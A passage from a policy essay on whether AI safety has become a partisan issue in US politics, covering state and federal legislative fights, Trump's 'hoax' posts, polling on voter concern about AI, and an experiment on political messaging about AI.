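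Congress had passed no law to replace an order that any president could cancel. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a bipartisan working group on AI. Its 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame Schumer for holding nine forums in private and so leaving the press and the public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. The bills that stalled dealt with deceptive election material, political advertising, personal data and high-risk uses of AI, so their failure is weak evidence about how either party would vote on catastrophic risk.

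### California's fight among Democrats

The first big legislative fight over catastrophic risk from AI took place in California, mostly among Democrats. Senate Bill 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass-casualty harm. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024, so at most one of the chamber's eight Republicans voted against it. In late August, after months of industry lobbying, an amended version passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the senate 30 to 9. Democrats held more than three quarters of the seats in both chambers, so they could pass the bill without Republican votes.

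The important opposition came from other Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed," and eight other California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Musk, who was then campaigning for Trump, endorsed it. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should guard against catastrophe but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener that relied mainly on disclosure.

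Closeness to the industry explains that quarrel better than party does. Newsom governs the state where most leading AI companies are based, and several of the letter's signers represented Silicon Valley.

Votes in New York's legislature were a better indication of what Republicans thought. In June 2025 the state senate passed a bill on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, by 58 to 1, and the Assembly passed it by 119 to 22. Given how many seats Democrats held, at least sixteen Republicans in each chamber must have voted for it. Republicans had too few seats to stop the bill, but they could have voted against it.

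### Preemption divides Republicans

In Congress, the main fight has been over whether to stop states from passing laws like these. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Only Republicans voted for it, but the vote is weak evidence of the parties' positions on AI, because the bill ran to about a thousand pages and dealt mostly with taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterward that she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted no if she had.

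The Senate voted on the moratorium separately on July 1, 2025. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The total exaggerates how much senators agreed, since Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it after his compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee collapsed and the moratorium had no chance of passing. Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on the use of musicians' voices. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had objected that the moratorium took power away from the states. A senator could share any of these concerns without having considered the risk of losing control of an AI system.

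Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill and failed again. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off certain federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some of Trump's supporters joined Democrats in opposing the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who was promoting his own AI legislation, argued that an executive order couldn't override state laws. By March 2026 the White House and House Republican leaders were on their third attempt in Congress, hoping to attach preemption to children's online safety bills that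 Democrats might support, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

The administration has also worked against a safety bill written by a Republican. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative and former Google sales manager, proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill," and the bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House's opposition evidently didn't end his career, though the result doesn't prove that voters cared about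 his bill.

Votes on preemption are a poor guide to views on safety, as Fiefia's position shows. He opposes broad preemption and wants states to keep control over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. But according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks because they cross state lines.

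Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to settle both questions in one bargain. Their draft bill of June 2026 would have required outside audits of the largest developers and imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, which was its most contested provision. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, including Scott Peters, a Democrat who had signed the letter against SB 1047. Labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

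Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quoted Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat worried about catastrophic risk. "We need to get Jay [Obernolte]'s legislation done," Liccardo said. He thought disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because both large developers and safety advocates supported them.

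### Trump calls the danger a hoax

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked real organizations, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry to slow down. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed him. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," in a post reproduced in The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*. He rejected new restrictions but not every role for government, writing that it already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

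On September 14 Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, comparing it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In a second post that day, which RedState reprinted in *Trump: AI Doom Talk Mirrors Russia and Impeachment Hoaxes* (2026), he claimed that people who fear AI will destroy the world and people who object to data centers in their neighborhoods were "the same people" who had once predicted that climate change would end the world.

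In Zaller's theory, messages like this comparison of AI safety to climate change are decisive. Most Republicans have no settled opinion on whether developers might lose control of an AI system, but they know where their party stands on climate change. If Republican voters accept the comparison, they can take a side on AI safety without learning anything about it. The comparison also links AI safety to data centers, the AI issue on which lawmakers already divide by party.

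Other Republican leaders backed Trump, although not always in his terms. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) lists Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson among his defenders. According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, Johnson told reporters Trump meant that people would not all be dead in ten years, a much milder claim that many people who want strict AI rules would also accept.

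Trump himself soon accepted some precautions, as long as they weren't binding. On September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court or agency can enforce it.

Democrats who may run for president in 2028 responded to the hoax posts within days. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) describes several of their proposals. Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight and "kill switches." Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania asked for federal rules that would "prioritize safety above all else." Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted inspectors inside the AI companies and an international treaty. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed that AI companies pay into a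 fund for workers, which addresses job losses rather than AI safety.

Older Democratic leaders also called for action on AI. Barack Obama asked Democrats to develop a framework covering safety, employment and children's well-being. Kamala Harris called for an AI slowdown, a federal oversight body and an agreement with China and other countries, according to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*.

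At least one prominent Republican candidate contradicted the president. On the day of the hoax posts, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wrote that "we must slow down development of AI" so the government could put stricter protections in place. Rogers had an electoral reason to say this, because he was in a close race against Abdul El-Sayed, who had called AI an existential risk three days earlier, but he evidently thought contradicting Trump on AI was politically safe.

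### Republican factions

The faction closest to the technology industry has had the most influence over the administration's policy. It mainly argues that regulation would slow American companies down and let China overtake them. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI in 2025, accused Anthropic that October of using "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would benefit it. Vance also belongs to this faction, judging by his Paris speech.

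Cruz opposes state regulation and has usually sided with this group, but he takes catastrophic risk seriously. After the midterms he said he hoped Republicans and Democrats would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Obernolte, a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI, also takes the danger seriously. Like the industry, he wants a single national standard instead of state regulation, but he would add mandatory audits.

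The populist right distrusts AI companies. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed a federal program to test advanced systems for dangers that include loss of control. Hawley also attacks AI companies over jobs and over chatbots that harm children. His liability bill could address all three concerns.

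Some religious conservatives have raised the same fear as Bannon but are friendlier to the technology. In May 2025, the evangelical leaders Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore wrote to Trump in support of AI that cures diseases but against building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control."

Most Republicans who have resisted the White House on AI have given reasons other than safety. Greene and Sanders defended the states' right to make their own laws. DeSantis has talked mainly about children, consumers and data centers. These Republicans are useful allies to safety campaigners in a fight over preemption, but it's unclear how many of them would support federal safety rules, which would also limit what states can decide.

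### Democratic factions

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, is the most prominent politician on the left to make catastrophic risk a central issue. In a December 2026 Senate speech, he called AI "a national emergency." According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, he plans to reintroduce a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements.

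Sanders also has economic objections to the industry that would remain even if AI were perfectly safe. In June 2026 he proposed that the public own half of every AI company. HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională* summarizes his two arguments. The first is that the companies built their systems from creative work taken from millions of people. The second, the only one about safety, is that public ownership would make it easier for the government to restrain AI that might harm people.

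Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York worked with Sanders on a proposal to halt new data centers, but she has put more emphasis on economics. At a House hearing in November 2025, she warned that AI investment might be a bubble that threatened the wider economy, and she opposed bailing out the companies if it burst. El-Sayed, who is closer to Sanders, wants to halt frontier research and stop companies from using AI to deny medical care or make hiring decisions.

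Sanders and Bannon want nearly the same thing on superintelligence. They would probably agree on little else in a bill, because Sanders would create a new federal department to run the policy and Bannon has spent years attacking federal agencies.

Most Democratic leaders want something milder than a ban. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. John Hickenlooper of Colorado favors outside evaluation and "clear rules of the road." Ruben Gallego of Arizona calls AI "a true existential threat," but has asked only for a select committee.

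Democrats who worry about burdening the industry have become quieter since 2024. Newsom, for example, vetoed SB 1047 but sped up oversight by executive order two years later. He is a likely presidential candidate, and Trump's posts gave him an opponent on the subject. Other Democratic governors have signed AI laws that the industry opposed. Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed one in 2026 after a technology trade group asked for a veto, although that law covers much more than catastrophic risk.

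### Plans for the new Congress

In January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him.

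AI became an issue in the Democrats' leadership contest. Hickenlooper withheld his endorsement and asked both candidates for majority leader to commit to a "day one plan for responsible regulation." Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer, replied with a letter promising to bring bipartisan AI bills to the floor and set up a joint committee of both chambers. He wanted to require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them legally liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer won reelection as leader on December 1. He had promised an "ambitious AI agenda" through a spokeswoman but had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

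Committee politics may slow the Democrats as much as Republican opposition does. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI, but some future committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their authority, as Lau and colleagues note. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to see details before supporting a new Senate committee. Cruz said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense." Wyden, a Democrat, and Cruz, a Republican, both have an interest in keeping their committees' powers.

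Investigations will probably come before laws, since Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes or Trump's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. Democrats disagree among themselves about whether to rely on liability, licenses, taxes or charters like those governments give banks.

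The parties have also continued to cooperate since the election. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. Johnson and Jeffries both support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill. The limits are mainly about competition with China, but they could later serve safety policy, because developers also need chips to train dangerous systems.

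Predictions for the coming year differ. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, expects a bill on frontier models to pass in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). National Law Review expects that comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major AI incident. Hashim's forecast would require Trump to reverse his position, at least in public. A reversal is conceivable, since he has already signed an accord acknowledging the need for outside auditors. But the accord was voluntary, so he and the companies were free to ignore it.

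### Do lawmakers vote by party?

By the first check, party-line voting, AI safety is not yet a partisan issue in Congress, because Congress has not held a floor vote on any bill mainly about catastrophic risk. The state votes, such as New York's, suggest that Republicans will support at least moderate safety rules. But those votes came before Trump called the danger a hoax, and Republicans in Congress depend on him more than a New York assemblyman does.

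The sponsorship of federal bills supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker evidence. Obernolte, a Republican, worked with Trahan, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, worked with Blumenthal, a Democrat. Members of both parties have proposed audits, incident reports and liability for developers. In Congress, support for a pause or a ban comes mostly from the Democratic left, although Rogers wanted a slowdown and Bannon, who is not in Congress, wants a ban. If Democrats adopted a pause as their official position, the parties would probably divide over it, and moderate Democrats would be unhappy.

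Preemption comes closer to dividing the parties. Most Democrats would accept federal rules only as a minimum that states can exceed, while the White House and Republican leaders in the House want to override state laws. Yet Republican governors and state legislators have been among the strongest opponents of preemption, and Trahan was willing to accept a temporary version. Hostility to the industry's influence is even less partisan, since Hawley and Sanders share it. Of all the AI issues, data centers are still the one where members are most likely to follow party lines.

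The sharpest disagreement over safety itself is between the president and the Democrats who want to succeed him. They disagree about whether the danger is real and whether the government needs new powers to deal with it. For now, Cruz and Obernolte agree with these Democrats that the danger is real, and partly agree that the government needs new powers.

The FRONTIER Act may be the first real test of where the parties stand. On November 19 Trahan outlined changes that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. The changes would also expand incident reporting and require audits when developers use AI to build more capable AI with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. If the House then passes the bill mostly with Democratic votes, the result will look like a party split over AI safety, although some Republicans may have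 voted no only because the bill no longer overrides state laws. A separate vote on the audit requirements would show more clearly whether Republicans object to the safety rules themselves.

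## What voters think, and how much it moves their votes

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI safety many times, though Congress has hardly voted on it. Most people in both parties say they want strict rules for powerful AI, but hardly anyone names AI as the issue that decides their vote. A politician deciding whether to take up the issue needs to know how firm those opinions are and how many votes depend on them.

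### What people fear

*AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, includes some of the most direct questions about losing control of AI. The institute, which ran the survey on June 10 and 11, is an advocacy group that favors regulating advanced AI. Eighty-four percent of respondents, including 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans, agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it. Eighty-two percent said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and the parties differed by one point. Eighty-six percent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems.

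These numbers probably exaggerate how worried people are. The first statement presents the danger as a fact and adds a demand on Congress, so someone who doubted the danger but saw no harm in Congress looking into it could not answer accurately. People also tend to agree with survey statements, especially on subjects they rarely think about. And few people would object to an off switch if they had to give up nothing for it.

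The number is much lower when pollsters ask what people expect to happen. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from May 29 to June 3 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Many more people expect AI to take jobs. Seven in ten did in March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov found that most younger and most older Americans expected fewer jobs.

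Concern about power bills is harder to place on this scale. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo described, 65 percent opposed data centers in their own communities, but only 10 percent of all respondents mentioned utility costs when they explained their views. Those respondents had to bring up bills themselves, while Jain's pollsters named extinction in their question, so the two polls don't show whether more Americans fear extinction or a higher electricity bill.

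In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 people, about six in ten midterm voters said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it. The Times Leader's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies* summarizes the poll.

### Do Democrats and Republicans disagree?

In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Eighty percent said yes, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, while 9 percent preferred speed. This question is better than the one about the off switch because it includes a tradeoff. But it combines AI safety with data security, so a person who worried only about hackers stealing their bank details could also say yes.

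The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between no regulation and mandatory safeguards, including protections against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control. Eighty-two percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans chose the safeguards.

The institute recruits its respondents from online panels of volunteers. Surveys that pick people at random are generally more trustworthy, and one of these found a wider gap. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers a February and March survey of 1,330 adults, 65 percent of whom said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center reports that 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans held that view. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is large, but a majority of each party is on the same side, so by the standard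 set out earlier the parties' voters differ only in enthusiasm.

In the institute's June survey, most Democrats (73 percent) and most Republicans (56 percent) chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI when the only other choice was no regulation. The institute's report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls partisan differences negligible and gives 11 points, on export controls, as the widest, but the gap on the ban is 17 points. The ban is also the proposal closest to the pause that some Democrats in Congress now want.

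Age divides people on AI more than party does. Sixty-one percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans told the institute they were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 41 percent among voters under 35 and 73 percent among those 65 and older.

So AI safety was not a partisan issue among voters as of the summer of 2026. But these surveys all predate Trump's hoax posts in September. They also report party averages, which could hide an early split among the voters who follow politics most closely.

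### Why the answers depend on the wording

In Zaller's model, people answer from whatever comes to mind, and on an unfamiliar subject much of that comes from the question itself. George Bishop and colleagues demonstrated this in the late 1970s, when about a third of the people they asked in Cincinnati offered an opinion on a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975."

Many voters know little about AI. In March 2026, just over half of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it, almost the same share as a year earlier. Congress had spent a year fighting over whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation, but when the Annenberg researchers asked about this, a third of respondents were unsure.

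The AI Policy Institute's survey shows how much such opinions can depend on the alternative offered. Sixty-three percent chose the temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21 percent of the same people chose it over mandatory safeguards. Support for keeping data centers out of the respondent's area fell from 57 percent to 38 percent when the alternative came with AI rules attached. These shifts are reasonable, since people were comparing different options each time. But they allow a campaigner and an industry lobbyist to give a senator very different figures, both truthful, for the share of voters who want to ban more powerful AI.

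Wording can even change which party is keener. The institute told respondents that the federal government was already working with AI companies to test models for national security risks, and asked whether they supported such tests. Sixty-five percent of Republicans did, compared with 56 percent of Democrats. Another question compared a safety review for AI to the review of new drugs, and this time 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans were in favor. Both questions are about the government checking models before release. The first probably reminded people of defense and of the Trump administration, and the second of the Food and Drug Administration. (The two questions also differed in format, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.)

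Opinion leans the same way however the question is worded. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. An advocacy group wrote all eight questions, but Gallup and Annenberg also found majorities on the same side. It seems safe to say that most Americans would rather have the government oversee advanced AI than leave it to the companies, but support for any particular plan can't be given as a precise number.

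### Worried people who rank AI low

Jain's survey also shows the difference between concern and salience among the same voters. Twenty-seven percent thought extinction from AI likely, and 25 percent thought it likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent who did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Six percent of all voters put AI in their top two, so the rate among everyone else was about 4 in 73, or one in eighteen. Rounding makes these ratios imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to make people barely more likely to prioritize AI.

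This is strange if one takes the answers literally. Some respondents may have meant that extinction is likely centuries from now. Others may think their representative can't do anything about it, or may have ticked "likely" to express a general dislike of AI. Each explanation would make the 27 percent a poor estimate of how many people a campaign about extinction could win over.

Other measures of salience give similar results. In July 2026, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) reports that 29 percent named something economic, while fewer than 4 percent named AI, too few for it to be listed among the main answers. AI came 29th in a survey by the Democratic pollster David Shor, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate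 AI?* (2026), which also points out that Americans have disliked social media for ten years without much political result. In April, only 6 percent of senior congressional staff thought AI or data centers would be among voters' top three issues in the midterms, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

More voters say AI matters to them when they can rate each issue separately. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports an autumn survey in which 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of sixteen issues, just behind gun policy and ahead of climate. Fifty-four percent of voters backing Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34 percent of those backing Republicans. Part of that gap is not specific to AI, because Democratic voters were about 13 points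 more likely, on average across the sixteen issues, to call an issue very important. Still, AI ranked ninth among Democratic voters and twelfth among Republican ones, so a Democratic politician has somewhat more reason to talk about it.

### How one electorate gave three answers

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, concludes from polls around the election that AI was on many voters' minds but was not a defining issue. In the state exit polls it cites, 55 percent of voters in Ohio, 57 percent in Texas and 53 percent in Mississippi called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But it also cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, in which less than 1 percent considered them the most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which respondents ranked them tenth of eleven issues.

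A hypothetical electorate shows how the figures fit together. Suppose 1,000 voters say whether each of eleven issues is a crucial, major or minor factor in their vote, and then name the most important one. The first three numbers for AI match the national NBC exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 percent in that poll called AI crucial and 33 percent called it major. The other numbers are invented.

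| Issue | Crucial | Major | Minor or none | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 600 | 300 | 100 | 395 |
| Each of eight other issues | 400 | 300 | 300 | 590 for all eight together |
| AI and data centers | 230 | 330 | 440 | 5 |
| Climate change | 200 | 250 | 550 | 10 |

An exit pollster adds the 230 and the 330 and reports that AI was a crucial or major factor for 56 percent of voters. A pollster who ranks the issues by how many people call them crucial puts AI tenth of eleven, ahead of only climate change. One who asks for the single most important issue finds that 5 voters in 1,000, or 0.5 percent, name AI. The same opinions produce all three results because the average voter in the table calls about four issues crucial, and 225 of the 230 who call AI crucial care even more about something else. A retiree who is furious about both grocery prices and a nearby data center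 would count toward the 56 percent but would name the cost of living as the top issue.

Gallup interviewed 1,057 registered voters by telephone from October 1 to 19 and asked which issues were "extremely important," according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. The economy and healthcare each got 50 percent, while climate change came last with 29 percent. AI ranked tenth of eleven, just above climate change, so despite its low rank, at least 29 percent of voters must have called it extremely important. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, notes that Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues.

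The exit poll figure looks less impressive beside the others from that night. About nine in ten voters in the AP poll called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. CNN's exit poll probably didn't offer AI as a choice, since the six top concerns listed in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) add up to 100 percent without it.

### Did AI change any votes?

None of these questions measures how many people voted differently because of AI. Voters who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor leaned Democratic, but many of them would have voted for Democrats anyway. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, but most of them still voted for Republican candidates.

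The best evidence that the issue changed votes is the August survey in Talking Points Memo. People who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate over the Republican by 48 percent to 25, and the link between opposition and Democratic support held after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But the survey had only 1,000 respondents, and the influence could run the other way. People who had already decided to vote Democratic might then have adopted the party's complaint about data centers, as Zaller's theory would predict.

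Pew found that 61 percent of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centers nearby, while 8 percent like leaders who do. Among Republican voters, the split was 44 percent to 14. Equally clear reactions to a politician's position on losing control of AI are hard to find.

If half of one percent of voters really did choose on AI alone, they could decide a very close race, and the gun lobby's history shows that a committed minority can influence primaries. But these voters would have to be willing to vote for either party and agree on what they wanted. They may not agree, since the group includes both people who vote on data center noise and people who vote on superintelligence.

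In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht questions whether these rankings are worth watching. He thinks AI politics "will be about politics, not AI," while many people in AI policy expect AI to rise in the issue polls until it ranks with the cost of living and abortion. The midterms partly support Leicht's view. Voters angry about prices gave Democrats control of the committees that write AI law, though few of those voters had AI in mind.

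### An experiment with politicians' speeches

Politicians might be able to raise the salience of AI by talking about it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) by surveying 11,418 adults in the United States (3,979), Germany (3,701) and Italy (3,738). They registered their plans in advance and ran the survey from October 10 to November 4, 2024.

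The researchers first measured what people knew and believed about AI. Asked how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, only 24 percent chose the correct answer, prediction, over a fixed set of rules or a copy of the human brain. That is fewer than the third who would get it right by guessing at random. Two thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

They then randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

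Among people who read no statement, 64 percent said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when they gave their reasons. Effects on support for specific policies were weaker and less logical. All three statements slightly increased support for redistribution, even the optimistic one, which predicted a boom.

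To measure mobilization, the researchers asked whether people would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. Among people who read no statement, 45 percent said they would. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. People with no settled opinion accounted for the drop. Among those willing to sign, the optimistic and balanced statements shifted support toward the balanced petition, which is why the researchers say that political messages reduced polarization.

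Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI more salient, because talking about it changes what people want from government but makes them less likely to act. This conclusion goes further than the results allow. A campaign for AI safety would sound more like the pessimistic statement than the other statements, and the pessimistic statement made people want more government action with no measurable effect on their willingness to sign.

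The experiment also can't show what would happen in a real party conflict. The politician was fictitious, so respondents couldn't react to the message based on which side it came from, and they didn't hear an opponent reply. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Saying one will sign a petition is also different from signing it, and signing is different from voting. About 3 percent of the sample signed on the website, and the researchers couldn't tell which statement those people had read.

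The bigger problem for AI safety is that the statements were about jobs and wages, not catastrophic risk. A warning that AI might kill people could frighten voters into action or strike them as absurd, and we can't predict which from their reactions to statements about employment. The survey also took place two years before the midterms, when parties in all three countries rarely mentioned AI in their platforms.

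### Neither party owns the issue

Four pollsters asked American voters in 2026 which party they preferred on AI. NBC's results come from Particle's *NBC Poll*, and the poll's dates and sample come from The Washington Times (2026). Fox News (2026) published its own poll, and Daniller and colleagues included AI in Pew's July survey. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported the New York Times/Siena result.

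| Poll | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, or both the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February 27 to March 3 | 1,000 registered voters | 19% | 20% | 57% |
| Fox News, April 17 to 20 | 1,001 registered voters | 51% | 46% | Not reported |
| Pew, July 6 to 12 | 3,554 adults | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 | Voters | 40% | 42% | Not reported |

All four results are effectively ties. More than half of respondents declined to choose a side in the NBC and Pew polls, which allowed it, while nearly everyone appears to have chosen one in the Fox poll. Among Fox's respondents, 84 percent of Republicans named their own party, which is broadly consistent with van der Brug's point about loyal partisans, and independents preferred the Democrats by 54 percent to 46.

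AI was the only issue in the Times's September poll on which Democrats did not lead. They were ahead by 7 points on the economy and 10 on the deficit. Some voters may associate Republicans with business and technology. The poll came out the day after Trump's hoax posts, too early to measure their effect. It also showed Republicans 15 points ahead among people aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30, a difference that probably has more to do with how those age groups feel about the parties than with AI.

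By the ownership check, AI is not yet partisan either. All four polls asked about AI in general, so they could have missed a party's lead on AI safety. None asked which party treats the issue as important, which is the question van der Brug prefers. The Democrats' victory may since have improved their standing on every issue, including AI. The people for either party to win over are the 51 percent who told Pew they agreed with neither party on AI. That share was no higher than 33 percent on any of the survey's eleven other issues.

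## The argument for keeping AI safety out of party politics

Neither party owns AI safety yet, and some of the people who work on it want to keep things that way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Once a party opposes a cause on principle, the cause loses its protections whenever that party governs.
2. Mass campaigns and elections fought over AI safety make such opposition more likely.
3. Congress can still pass useful AI laws if members of both parties work on them quietly.
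4. Advocates should therefore avoid mass campaigning, or at least put it off.

Different writers have supplied different parts of this argument, and they don't all reach the same conclusion.

### What one hostile party can undo

Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. If one party comes to treat AI safety as the other party's cause, safety rules will last only as long as their supporters keep winning elections. If each party has an even chance in every presidential election, the party that favors the rules has a one in eight chance of winning three in a row. A party that returns to power can restore most policies it lost, but restoring a safety rule won't help if a company built a system it can't control during the four years the rule was gone.

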